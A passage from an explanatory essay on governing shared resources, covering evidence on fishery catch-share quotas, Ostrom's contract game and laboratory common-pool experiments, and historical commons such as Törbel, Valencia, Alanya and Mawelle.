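Governments might have given quotas to fisheries that were already in better shape, so the researchers also compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or of the same type of fish. Elsewhere, the share of fisheries in collapse was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under quotas roughly cancelled out that rise. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, 9% would have been in collapse in 2003, instead of about 27%.

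The catch is a rough guide to the number of fish. A strict quota can push it below a tenth of its record level while the stock is recovering, which would make quotas look worse than they are. Catches can also stay high while the stock shrinks, as the hourly cod catch of Newfoundland's trawlers did.

Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 stocks and a wider range of quota systems, including ones without trading. They found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been doing better than the rest. When they allowed for national income, population growth and other changes, the estimated reduction in collapse from quotas fell from 10 percentage points to 7. The effect was small for most of the first 15 years, but reached 11 points after 20 years and 21 after 26.

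To test whether quotas themselves prevent collapse, Isaksen and Richter used tradable permits for forests, water and pollution in neighbouring countries. Such permits might encourage a government to adopt fishing quotas but should not affect its fish directly. Two versions of this test showed quotas reducing collapse by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two others, including the one with the most controls, showed no clear effect. When they looked only at new collapses, the method gave a reduction of 8 to 10 points a year, which is impossible for a typical fishery because only about 3% collapse in a typical year. These estimates are therefore too imprecise to settle the size of the effect.

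They found quotas more effective for fast-growing and valuable species, and where fishermen could trade their quotas and the law protected ownership well. The slow-growing stocks that Clark worried about benefited less. Warm countries have many fast-growing species, but their courts are often weak.

Studies that measure the fish directly are less favourable. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) studied 345 stocks and found evidence, which Isaksen and Richter describe as fairly weak, that catch shares help managers reach targets. They found no strong link between catch shares and stock size, though quotas did seem to prevent some of the worst overfishing. Costello and Corbett Grainger later found that quotas helped depleted stocks and made no difference to healthy ones, which would explain how quotas could prevent collapses without raising average stock size.

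The official limit on the total catch probably matters more to the fish than who owns the shares. *Regulating Biological Resources* compares depleted American stocks with similar European ones and finds that the American law requiring managers to rebuild them raised their numbers by 52%. Catches and revenue recovered at least to their earlier levels. Spiegel and colleagues also argue that, under catch shares, the conservation happens when officials set the limit. They do credit the shares with reducing the unwanted fish that boats throw back, by an average of 31% within five years, according to one study.

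### Jobs and the price of entry

In the clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast, the first in the United States to have transferable quotas, the number of crew jobs fell from about 600 to about 250 in seven years. Spiegel and colleagues also report an estimated 29% fall in crew positions between 2007 and 2015 in the New England fishery for cod, haddock and similar fish, which adopted catch shares in 2010. Their report is openly critical of catch shares, and its reviewers included the Catch Shares Reform Coalition. But they acknowledge that the New England fleet had been shrinking since the 1990s, so catch shares explain only part of the decline. The number of boats making trips fell by 14% in the three years before the change and by 37% in the five years after it.

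The Environmental Defense Fund (2012), which campaigns for catch shares, found that total employment grew in the fisheries it studied while many part-time jobs gave way to fewer full-time ones. Employment can grow while the number of jobs falls because a short season needs many people for a few days, and a longer one needs fewer people for more hours. A crew member who fished for halibut two days a year and had other work the rest of the time lost less than a clam fisherman with no other work. Holland, Kasperski and Abbott (2025) found substantial consolidation in the fisheries of the West Coast and Alaska between 1981 and 2022, but they attribute it to licence limits and government buyouts of boats as well as catch shares.

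Crews have had more to lose than boat owners, which broadly fits Weitzman's argument. American managers usually gave out the first shares according to each boat's past catch, and the hired captains and crews who had caught the fish got none. In the clam fishery, some owners received credit for illegal catches. Many small firms could then earn more by leasing out their quota than by fishing, and the boat owners who leased it from them often deducted the cost from their crews' pay.

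Newcomers have to buy the quota that the first owners got for free. One fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico calculated that he would need 50,000 lb of quota to earn $150,000 a year, and that it would cost $2 million. Borrowing that much at 5% interest would cost $100,000 a year, two-thirds of what he hoped to earn. The high price is partly a sign of success, because nobody would pay $40 for the right to catch a pound of fish a year in a fishery without profits. But the profits go to whoever sold the quota. Auctions would have let the government collect this money, and American law allows them if they are fair.

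Limits on ownership have done little to stop concentration. The clam fishery had no cap until 2022, when managers set one at 35% of the quota for surfclams and 40% for ocean quahogs, both higher than the share any company had ever held. In New England, Blue Harvest, a company owned by a Dutch investment firm, bought 12 boats and 27 permits in 2020. By 2022 it held 12% of the region's permitted groundfish catch. The next year it went bankrupt, owing more than 2,200 creditors, including fishermen, shipyards and supply stores.

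Alaska's halibut managers tried harder to keep quota among working fishermen. They banned most leasing, generally required the owner of a share to be on board, and set aside part of the catch for villages on the Bering Sea. Some owners have met the onboard requirement by riding along while others fish. A 2024 review found that many small communities still had little access to the fishery.

Restrictions like these need not do much economic harm. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) studied Norwegian coastal fisheries where the government gave each boat a quota but tightly limited trading. Productivity still rose, and so did prices for some of the main species. Fishermen with a guaranteed quota have no need to race for fish, whether or not they can sell the quota. Badly designed restrictions can leave quotas unused, though. To protect small operators, Alaska did not let fishermen sell very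 small halibut quotas, and some of those quotas were worth too little for their owners to use.

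## Agreement and enforcement among the users themselves

Fishermen who hold catch shares still depend on officials to set the total and on inspectors to catch cheats. Ostrom asked whether users could agree on a limit and enforce it themselves, and sketched one way in Game 5, the last of the herding games in *Governing the Commons*. The two herders negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow. They discuss how to share the grass and the cost of having someone enforce the deal. A contract takes effect only if both accept it.

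The herders split the enforcer's fee of e units of profit equally. Under a contract to graze half of L each, a herder earns 10 − e/2. If either herder refuses the contract, they play the original game, in which both overuse the meadow and earn 0.

| | Herder 2 accepts | Herder 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 accepts** | 10 − e/2 each | 0 each |
| **Herder 1 refuses** | 0 each | 0 each |

If the enforcer charges 6, each herder pays 3 and keeps 7. Neither can gain by refusing, so agreement is a Nash equilibrium, and it remains one as long as each herder's share of the fee is below 10. At 10, the fee takes everything the contract is worth and nobody has a reason to sign. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, since accepting achieves nothing if the other herder refuses, but it is a weak one because accepting never leaves a herder worse off than refusing and may bring 7.

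The veto also means that neither herder can do worse than the 0 of the original game, whereas an agency that was right 70% of the time left both with −1.4. If one herder proposes a contract based on a wrong estimate of how many animals the meadow can feed, the other can reject it. The enforcer may not need wardens, because herders who negotiated the contract themselves have a reason to report a breach.

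Ostrom thought the herders would agree only to an equal split of the grass and the cost, because either could veto a contract. The payoffs alone don't imply this. A herder offered terms worth 3 does better to sign than to go back to 0, so an unequal contract can also be an equilibrium. Equal shares are likely if both herders think them fair, or if the one with the worse offer expects to go on bargaining.

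With more people, each is tempted to stay out of an agreement that the others keep. If seven of the eight families on the example pasture limited themselves to 4.5 animals each, the eighth could stay out and earn about $103. Requiring everyone's consent removes this temptation, because one refusal cancels the contract for all, but it also lets one stubborn family block the agreement for the other seven.

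Contracts of this kind exist. Firms in long business relationships often name a private arbitrator to avoid the courts, and professional sports leagues hire their own people to police players, who are tempted to cheat in every game. Ostrom acknowledged that the arrangement in Game 5 can fail, since herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can support, their monitoring may break down, and an enforcer may promise more than he can deliver.

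### Three puzzles behind the contract

An obvious objection to Game 5 is that it relies on somebody enforcing the contract without fail. Ostrom acknowledged that this is what game theorists mean by a binding contract, and that she had made the same assumption about the perfect agency. The game therefore explains how users could choose their own terms if they already had a reliable enforcer, but it does not explain groups that must enforce the rules themselves.

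Ostrom divided the missing explanation into three puzzles: who supplies the rules, why anyone keeps a promise to follow them, and who monitors compliance. Good rules benefit everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to create them. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) therefore called making rules a second-level dilemma, on top of the original problem of overuse, and enforcing them a third-level one. A theory in which selfish users cannot solve the original problem gives no reason to expect them to solve the other two.

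On the example pasture, an enforced limit of 4.5 animals is worth $24.50 a season to each of the eight families. Suppose that arranging it takes $60 worth of somebody's time. One family could do all the work and recover the $60 by the third season, though it would rather a neighbour did it. This is a game of chicken, like mending the village pump, so the families may be slow to set up the rules but can still do so. With a hundred families, the limit is worth only about $3 a season to each, and persuading the other ninety-nine takes far longer, so no family would do it alone for the money.

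Commitment is harder, because a family that promised restraint at the meeting still gains by breaking its word.

Monitoring looks like the hardest puzzle. If one family puts out a single animal too many, each of the others loses about $1.13, because each of its 4.5 animals loses 25 cents in value. A family that confronts the offender takes on all the trouble of the quarrel, while the other six get most of the benefit. Unless the quarrel is very little trouble or prevents many later breaches, each family has a selfish reason to free-ride and leave enforcement to the others. The puzzles are also linked, because people have little reason to believe promises that nobody checks, or to draft rules they expect others to ignore.

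### Promises that depend on other people

Ostrom answered that users commit themselves to following the rules on the condition that most of the others do. They would not hold back while others stripped the pasture, but unlike the herder in the prisoner's dilemma, they do not overuse it regardless of what others do. Their cooperation can survive a few lapses, unlike cooperation that rests on a threat to overuse forever after a single breach.

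Someone who has made a promise of this kind needs to know whether the others are keeping theirs, so monitoring benefits the person who does it. A herder who counts his neighbours' cattle learns whether they are taking advantage of his restraint. Some rules also make monitoring almost effortless. In the fishery at Alanya, a fisher assigned to one of the best spots will be there early in the morning anyway, and will notice anyone else who has set a net there.

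Being able to watch one another easily solves only part of the monitoring problem, because noticing a breach is much easier than acting on it. The neighbour who sees the extra cow still has to complain, and may make an enemy. Ostrom's answer works only if at least some people are willing to do this when it isn't in their interest.

It also needs enough people who hold back when others do, whom economists call conditional cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional cooperator who earns 11 by exploiting a neighbour's restraint dislikes the result enough to value it at less than the 10 earned when both hold back. The true payoffs are then those of an assurance game.

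In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published a way to identify these people. They asked players how much they would put into a shared pot for each possible average contribution by the others. Each unit a player put in returned less than a unit to that player, so a selfish player would give nothing. About half the players gave more when others gave more, and about three in ten gave nothing whatever the others gave.

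Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average, so this kind of cooperation declines over time unless something sustains it. If everybody gives nine-tenths of what the group gave last time, contributions halve in about seven rounds.

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom argues that each user weighs the expected gain from new rules against the burden of drawing them up, changing old habits and policing the rules for years afterwards. New rules can pass if the gain outweighs the burden for enough users to carry the decision, and that number depends on whether the village decides by majority, by consensus or through a headman. She expected people to organise after they noticed scarcity but before the resource was too badly damaged, and more readily if they lived mainly from it, could check its condition easily and already trusted one another.

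If eight families share a pasture, five of them could vote themselves most of the grazing. If those five also have to police the pasture, an unfair rule makes more work for them, because the other three will keep trying to get round it. If the state does the policing, the majority can be greedy without taking on that work. Outside enforcement makes an agreement more secure, but it may therefore also make it less fair.

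### Eight players who cannot talk

Case studies can't settle whether people behave in this way, because a village that keeps its promises differs from one that doesn't in many other ways. Ostrom therefore worked with two economists at Indiana University, James Walker and Roy Gardner, to set up a commons in a computer laboratory. They published the results of the basic game in 1990.

Eight players sat at terminals and divided tokens between two markets in every round. The first market paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The second paid according to the formula for the example pasture, in cents instead of dollars. The experimenters did not mention cattle or fish. The players knew the formula and had tables of its results. After each round they saw the group's total but not individual choices. A session ran for 20 to 30 rounds and lasted at most two hours.

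As with the pasture's animals, the group earns the most with a total of 36 tokens in the second market, and the equilibrium is 64, or 8 each. Both totals are the same whether each player has 10 or 25 tokens to spend in a round. Ostrom reports that groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned on average 37% of the largest possible gain over what the first market paid, slightly less than the 39.5% they would have earned at the equilibrium. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned −3%, so they would have done slightly better by staying out of the second market.

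The 37% fits the theory, but few players put in the 8 tokens it predicts. They put in more and more until the return dropped sharply, cut back, and then increased their tokens again when the return recovered.

Those swings may explain why groups with more tokens did so much worse than the equilibrium. Suppose a group alternates between 40 tokens and 88. Its average is 64, the equilibrium, but it earns 320 cents in one round and loses 352 in the next. A group with only 10 tokens per player can never put in more than 80. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial players with simple rules of thumb like those the human players seemed to follow. The artificial players produced the same swings, and the same gap between groups with 10 tokens per player and groups with 25.

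People who could not talk to each other overused the shared resource about as badly as Gordon's fishermen, or worse, but not because they followed the calculation Hardin described.

### Talk, fines and both together

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, added ways for the players to govern themselves. The title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Some groups could talk once, others could talk before every round, and some could fine one another. Standard theory predicts that none of this matters. Talk does not change the payoffs, and no selfish player in a game with a known end would pay to impose a fine that benefits the rest of the group.

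In the version with repeated talk, players played ten rounds without talking, then sat facing one another to talk before each further round. They still made their decisions privately. If the total was higher than they had agreed, they knew somebody had cheated but not who.

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the possible return | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing but choose** | 10 | 37% | |
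| **Nothing but choose** | 25 | −3% | |
| **Talk once** | 25 | A little over half | |
| **Talk before every round** | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| **Talk before every round** | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| **Fine one another** | 25 | 39%, but no gain after the cost of fining | |
| **Talk once, then fine** | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | |
| **Choose their own fines** | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| **Decline to have fines** | 25 | 56% | 42% |

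Talking made the largest difference for its cost. Players used it to work out the best total investment, agree on how much each would invest, and scold anyone who broke the agreement. Ostrom quotes one complaint, that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and notes that such remarks often got the unknown offender to comply again. When players had 10 tokens each, they broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions.

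Discussion may help partly because eight people will find the best total in a table of payoffs sooner together than alone, whether or not they trust one another. But that doesn't explain why they kept their promises, since each player could see from the same table how much they could gain by cheating.

The gap between groups with 10 tokens per player and groups with 25 comes more from how much damage a cheater can do than from how often players cheat. If seven players keep to about 4.5 tokens each and the eighth cheats as profitably as possible, the group loses about 2% of its possible return when each player has 10 tokens and 19% when each has 25. The harm one cheater can do is a reason to limit the size of boats or nets as well as the catch.

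A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. To make this possible, the experimenters let everyone see what each player had done. Players fined each other often, although the prediction was that they never would, and they did so more when fining cost less or the fine was larger. Most fines went to the heaviest users. Some seemed to be revenge by players who had been fined, against light users they suspected of fining them. The fines and fees used up all that the group gained from better behaviour.

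When the players had one discussion before the fines became available, returns rose to 85% of the maximum. The best results came from players from earlier sessions who decided for themselves whether to have fines, how large to make them and how many tokens to put in. Four of the six groups adopted fines and reached 93% of the maximum return. The other two broke their agreements ten times as often.

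This is the closest that laboratory experiments come to answering all three puzzles at once, though the evidence is thin. It comes from only six groups, and groups that agree to be fined may have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case the fines would not fully explain their success. The experimenters also solved much of the monitoring puzzle in advance, because the computer identified every heavy user and collected every fine, like the unfailing enforcer of Game 5. The players still had to be willing to pay to punish others.

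Later experiments support the result on talk more strongly than the result on fines. By 2021, researchers had compared common-pool games with and without talk in 24 laboratory experiments, and talk improved the outcome in every one. Players even paid for the chance to talk. Seven experiments let players fine one another without outside help, and only one produced a substantial gain. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a contribution game they had run in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves had, so the revenge that Ostrom's team noticed in Indiana was not an isolated case.

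In 2000 Walker, Gardner, Ostrom and Andrew Herr ran an experiment that was close to a direct test of Game 5. Players proposed how much each member could take and then voted, and the experimenters enforced any proposal that passed. Groups that adopted a proposal came close to the best possible return. Requiring unanimity, which gives everyone a veto, worked slightly better than majority voting. When other researchers gave players different harvesting costs, groups were much less likely to agree on anything.

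### A resource that grows back

A formula that resets after every round leaves out Hardin's worry that today's use affects tomorrow's stock. Marco Janssen, who studies how people and ecosystems affect each other, built a game that includes this effect. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which five players move figures around a shared on-screen field of 1,000 squares and collect green tokens worth a cent each. An empty square is more likely to refill when more of its eight neighbours hold tokens. Players who race for the tokens soon strip the field bare, and it never recovers.

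After one round of open access, players could pay to have the field divided into equal plots, with moderate enforcement by the computer. About half of them paid. Earnings rose by the third round, but so did inequality. Groups that chose the division did not do significantly better or worse than groups on which the experimenters had imposed it.

That last result conflicts with the 93% figure for the self-governing groups in Indiana, and other studies that Janssen and colleagues review are mixed. In one, players contributed more to a shared pot under a rule they had chosen than under the same rule imposed by the experimenter. In another, groups that voted on how heavily to patrol a lake earned less than groups with a fixed patrol, perhaps because they voted before they had any experience of the game. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*,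 surveyed two decades of such experiments and concluded that nearly all the rules improve cooperation once in force, but that players do not always choose them.

In 2010 Janssen's team used a similar field to test communication and punishment. More than 400 students took part, according to the press release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). In *Science paper*, a short note on the experiment, Janssen (2010) stresses that each player makes many decisions in a four-minute period while the field keeps changing. Some groups could exchange messages between periods, some could give up a token to take two away from another player, and some could do both.

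Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, found that players punished one another readily, but that punishment did not raise the harvest unless they could also talk. Talking did raise it, and groups that had talked kept doing better after the experimenters stopped allowing it. Talking probably matters because the field changes by the second, and nobody can tell how much is too much until the group has said so. A player who loses tokens without explanation doesn't learn what they did wrong.

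Talk works less well when players cannot see what the others are doing. In 2013 Janssen reported that groups with limited information about one another's harvests found it harder to make effective rules, as one would expect if each player's promise depended on the others keeping theirs. The cost of punishing also remains a problem, even under rules meant to solve it. In a 2020 experiment by Karolina Safarzynska, players paid a tax for the right to fine others, and in some groups anyone who had not paid the tax was also fined. Many more players paid it in those groups, but the groups earned only a little more.

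### Firewood and a weak rule in Colombia

In a study published in 2000, Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a common-pool game in three rural areas of Colombia where people lived partly from forests and fisheries. Villagers in groups of eight decided how many months to spend gathering firewood, knowing that cutting trees would spoil everyone's water. The group would have done best if each player had gathered for one month, and purely selfish players would have gathered for six, but the villagers chose something in between.

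Some groups could then talk before each decision. Others had an outside rule that limited everyone to one month, with a small chance of inspection and a modest fine. Under standard theory, even this weak rule should have helped, because it made overuse slightly less profitable. People cut back at first, but they soon found that inspections were rare and went back to gathering more, until their choices were closer to those of purely selfish players than they had been without the rule. The groups that could talk but had no outside rule did better than the regulated groups.

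The researchers concluded that the regulation had crowded out the villagers' concern for one another. A person who holds back out of decency may stop once it has become a matter of avoiding a small fine. A simpler explanation for the rise in gathering may be that players learned how rarely the inspector came, but this does not explain why they became more selfish than before. That increase in selfishness makes the result worrying for governments that issue rules without the money to enforce them.

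Of six experiments on weakly enforced quotas published by 2021, two found that the quota reduced use, and four found that the benefit did not last. Users do not always vote for strong enforcement. In a 2012 study by Maria Alejandra Velez, Stranlund and James Murphy, Colombian fishers could vote on the penalties, and about 80% did not vote for any level that would have deterred a selfish player.

### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

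A 2010 study by Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld linked laboratory behaviour to a real commons. They worked with 49 groups in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia that held rights to use and manage their own sections of forest. Members played a game much like Fischbacher's, stating how much they would contribute for each amount an anonymous partner might give. The researchers also asked how much time people spent patrolling the forest, and used counts of young trees to judge its condition.

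About a third of the players were conditional cooperators, who hold back if others do. Their share ranged from none in some groups to nearly nine in ten in others, and groups with more of them had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent about 50% more time on patrol than free riders did, although patrolling is tiring and its benefits go to everyone. Ostrom's answer depends on people like these, who will both limit their own use and make the effort to check on others.

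The study measured both behaviour in a game and trees on a hillside, so it avoids the objection that laboratory results have no bearing on real forests. Its weakness is that a healthy forest may also make people more cooperative. People who have seen restraint rewarded for years may come to expect it of strangers, and play accordingly.

Kosfeld and Rustagi returned to the same setting for a 2015 study in which the groups' real leaders could punish other players. Forests were doing well in groups whose leaders punished to promote equality and efficiency, and badly in groups whose leaders punished indiscriminately. Together with the fines in Indiana, this suggests that what people punish matters at least as much as whether they punish.

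### Stakes of a few cents, and two hours

A player in the Indiana game with 10 tokens earned 91 cents a round if the whole group held back and 66 cents in equilibrium, a difference of $5 to $7.50 over a session. A herder deciding whether to sell a cow before the dry season faces a larger temptation, so the experiments may overstate the strength of promises. But the punishments were small as well. A player can easily forget a scolding from strangers, while a villager who cheats may have to live among the people he cheated, and may find nobody willing to help with his harvest. The bias could go either way, and raising the stakes from cents to dollars would not remove it.

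The sessions were also short. Janssen and colleagues grant that an hour or two with young players reveals little about long-term processes or about older people who have governed a real commons. No group had to maintain its agreement through a drought, the death of the person who had proposed it, or a jump in the price of beef. The groups nearly always had fewer than ten members, and no newcomers arrived to compete for the profits. An experimenter counted every token and made sure that nobody threatened anyone or walked off with the money. Many real users can't rely on that much order.

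Experiments with people other than students remove one of these doubts. Janssen and colleagues report that Cárdenas reproduced the main Indiana results with Colombian villagers, who knew one another. Experiments in many other societies found similar results on average, but with much more variation, which depended on the place and the people.

The evidence is divided on whether players behave in everyday life as they do in the game. In Brazil, Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found in 2011 that fishermen who cooperated more in an experiment also used nets and traps that let more of the small catch escape. In 2008, Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking found little connection between behaviour in games and everyday behaviour among the Tsimane of Bolivia. According to Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, economists and anthropologists are still debating and testing the question.

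Researchers also use such games to study cooperation on climate change. *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 sources that do so. Its authors note that the games simplify the trade-off between individual and collective interests, which lets researchers vary one influence at a time. This control makes the Indiana sessions good evidence that talk changes behaviour. Finding out whether an agreement can last for generations requires studying commons that have lasted that long.

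## Ostrom's design principles and how they have been tested

Most of Ostrom's evidence on lasting commons came from other people's fieldwork. For her doctorate in the early 1960s, she studied water users near Los Angeles who set up their own arrangements to keep seawater out of the aquifers they pumped from. About fifteen years later, a colleague asked why she was so sure the arrangements still worked, and she had no good answer. She passed the question to a doctoral student, William Blomquist, who found that they did still work and that the groundwater was in much better condition.

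Ostrom could not base a general theory on a few aquifers. In 1985 she joined a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences on common property. She found that anthropologists, historians, engineers and others had already described many shared resources in detail, usually without reading one another's work. Her colleagues at Indiana University listed nearly 1,000 cases, and later almost 5,000. From these they picked a much smaller set of studies based on long fieldwork that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. They filled in a standard form for each case so they could compare, for example, a Japanese forest with a Spanish canal.

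Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalled spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics without finding any. Lasting systems had very different rules about who could take what, and when. So she looked for more general features that lasting systems had and failed ones lacked. She called these design principles, though she doubted that the irrigators and fishers had such principles in mind.

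### Taking turns at Alanya

In the early 1970s, boats in the fishery at Alanya, Turkey, raced for the best spots, which raised everybody's costs, and the crews sometimes fought. The local cooperative, which included about half of the hundred or so fishers, began trying out ways to share the spots. According to Ostrom, developing the present rules took more than ten years of trial and error.

Every September the fishers list every licensed fisher, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and name every usable site. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not stop fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting sites. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so the rotation gives every boat a similar chance at them.

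The rotation makes cheats easy to spot and gives the crew they displace a strong reason to stop them. A boat that takes a good site out of turn deprives another crew of one of its best days. That crew will defend the site, and the other fishers will back it because they want the same support on their own good days. Breaches were few, and the fishers settled them in the local coffeehouse.

But these rules did not limit the total catch or the number of licence holders. If more people fished at Alanya, each boat would get a good site less often. The fishers also had no regular meeting at which to change the rules. Ostrom therefore rated the arrangement as fragile.

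### Cows and timber at Törbel

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people high above the Rhone valley. Families there own their fields, gardens and vineyards, and hold the summer pastures and the forests in common. Records of these rights go back to 1224, and in 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate the commons more closely. Under its law, buying land in Törbel did not give an outsider any right to graze the common pasture or fell timber.

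A regulation of 1517, still in force when Netting wrote, forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. English villages had the same rule, called levancy and couchancy, with the same weakness. An official could fine offenders and kept half of each fine.

All the cows go up together in the care of a few herdsmen, who make cheese from the milk. At the end of the summer, each family receives cheese according to the number of cows it sent. The villagers have to count the cows anyway to divide the cheese, so enforcing the limit on cows takes almost no extra work. For timber, a forester marks the trees, teams of households fell them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decides who gets which pile. The teams gain nothing by making one pile bigger, because they don't know who will get it.

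Netting concluded that the land had kept its productivity for centuries. Part of the reason may be limited population growth, which was Hardin's own subject. Until the nineteenth century, villagers married late, many never married and others emigrated, which held down the number of families with cows.

The villagers were also familiar with private property, so ignorance of it does not explain why they shared the pasture. Netting thought that common ownership suits land with low, unreliable yields that are hard to improve, especially if herds need a large area and the roads and barns take many people to build. The vineyards at Törbel differed on nearly all of these points. Most Swiss alpine pasture is still common property, and Ostrom reports that overgrazing is rare. It happens where the limits are too loose or where several villages use one pasture without rules that bind them all.

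### Water at Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia met in 1435 to approve written rules, some of which were already centuries old. The region is dry, and the Turia river, which feeds its canals, used to alternate between drought and flood. The farmers on each of seven main canals still elect a chief, called a syndic.

When water is moderately scarce, it passes down each channel from farm to farm. A farmer opens his gate when his turn comes, takes as much as his crops need without wasting any, and closes it. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. The next farmer is therefore usually standing nearby, watching both his neighbour and the ditch-rider, an employee who patrols the canal. In a severe drought, the syndic takes over and sends water first to the crops that need it most.

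Disputes over irrigation water in Valencia go to the Water Court, which has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for centuries. The syndics hear both sides without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in question takes no part in the decision.

Nearby Castellón ran its canals in much the same way, and its fine books survive for two years of the fifteenth century. Guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances to steal in a year, or 25,000 chances in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but even if they caught only one thief in ten, farmers resisted the temptation more than nine times out of ten.

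They did so even though a fine was usually a few pennies and stolen water could occasionally save a whole season's crop. A selfish farmer would have stolen water whenever it was worth more than the fine, unless he also cared about his reputation among the people he met at the canal every fortnight.

An irrigation system's long survival does not prove that its farmers put the water to its best use. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson compared the Spanish systems and judged Alicante's, where farmers buy and sell water by the hour, the most efficient and Valencia's the least. Their comparison left out the costs of the water and of running the canals. Ostrom called the lasting systems successful but did not claim they were optimal.

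### Too many nets at Mawelle

At Mawelle, a village on the south coast of Sri Lanka, crews of eight fished by hauling enormous nets onto the beach. The best catches came at dawn on the harbour side. The villagers put the nets in a fixed order. Each net got a dawn on the harbour side, then one on the rocky side, and then went to the back of the queue. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there around 1970, never saw a quarrel about whose turn it was, although the village was violent and three men were murdered during his stay.

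The system developed when there were about twenty nets. A 1933 law limited the village to the 32 nets then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then opened the market for fresh fish, and the price rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. Anyone who built a net got as many turns as everybody else, which left the other owners with fewer. By 1945 there were 71 nets.

The fishers knew what was happening, and they petitioned the government three times before an official agreed in 1946 to limit the nets to 77. The number crept up to 84, and in 1964 a local businessman, David Mahattea, persuaded his member of parliament to let him add more. A rival faction did the same after the next election, which brought the total to 108. In 1966 some of the older owners tried to shut out the new nets by restarting the sequence before the newcomers' turn. A fight broke out at sea,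 a boat overturned, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

By 1971 the average net was used seven times a year. The same number of hauls shared among twenty nets would have given each about 35. A man with one share in one net could expect to fish in the good season only every third year, and earned less than he needed to live on in the other two. Ostrom presents Mawelle as a case of lost rent, much like that of Gordon's fishermen, and does not say that the fish ran out. The village had rules for sharing the beach, and some people there wanted a limit on nets, but only politicians, who wanted votes, had the power to refuse a net.

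### Eight features of lasting commons

Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries. People have to know where the resource ends and who may use it, because otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save. Suppose the eight families on the example pasture limited their combined herd to 36 animals, and a stranger could graze animals there too. The stranger would earn the most, $81, by bringing 18 animals, which would halve every family's income. Törbel's old law on outsiders who bought land protected it from this, but Mawelle had no such protection.

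The rules also have to suit the place, and what people receive has to match what they contribute. A limit copied from somewhere else may be far too high or too low, and people who do most of the work for little of the benefit tend to give up. Valencia's farmers take turns drawing as much water as they need, but in drier Murcia each farmer's turn lasts a fixed time. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies share a dam that the river damages every year. Three of them together supply 48% of the labour and materials and get 55% of the water, another three supply 30% and get 25%, and the other three supply 22% and get 20%.

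Most of the people who live under the rules should be able to help change them. Users are the first to notice when conditions change, while a distant official may never notice. Alanya's fishers could experiment for a decade because they could change their own rules. But the requirements for changing rules can be too strict. When rising wages made common work more expensive in Switzerland, villages that needed a unanimous vote adapted more slowly than the rest.

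Somebody has to watch the resource and its users, and that person has to answer to the users. Monitoring is one of Ostrom's three puzzles, since everybody benefits from it, whoever does the work. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied Japanese mountain villages, most of which solved the puzzle by hiring men to patrol the common land on horseback. The patrolmen could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught, and they kept both. Because the village appointed them, it could dismiss them, whereas villagers can seldom dismiss a government warden who takes bribes.

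Penalties should start small and rise for people who offend again. This surprised Ostrom, who had studied the police for fifteen years and knew the economists' advice that a punishment must outweigh the gain from the crime. But a small penalty is enough to show the offender that somebody noticed, and a large one may embitter a normally honest person who was in trouble that year. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's volume describes an irrigation system in Nepal where neighbours might take a cow from a farmer who ignored a warning. They penned it in the middle of the village, where everybody knew whose it was, and the village council gave out the milk until he paid a modest fee. In Japan, the most severe penalty was banishment.

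Even simple rules need interpreting, so users need a quick and inexpensive way to settle disputes. If every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal, somebody has to decide whether a nine-year-old counts as a person and whether four hours count as a day. Otherwise, households that send strong adults will feel cheated and start sending children too. Irrigators in Valencia take their disputes to a water court, and fishers in Alanya settle theirs in the coffeehouse.

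Governments must at least tolerate the users' rules. If they don't, anyone who dislikes a local decision can appeal to outside authorities, as Mahattea did. Outside rules can also make fishers act against their own interest in restraint. When Canada began licensing its Atlantic fishers in the 1970s, people who feared later limits took out licences just in case. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from about 15,000 in 1974 to 35,000 in 1980, when by one estimate only about 11,000 were fishing.

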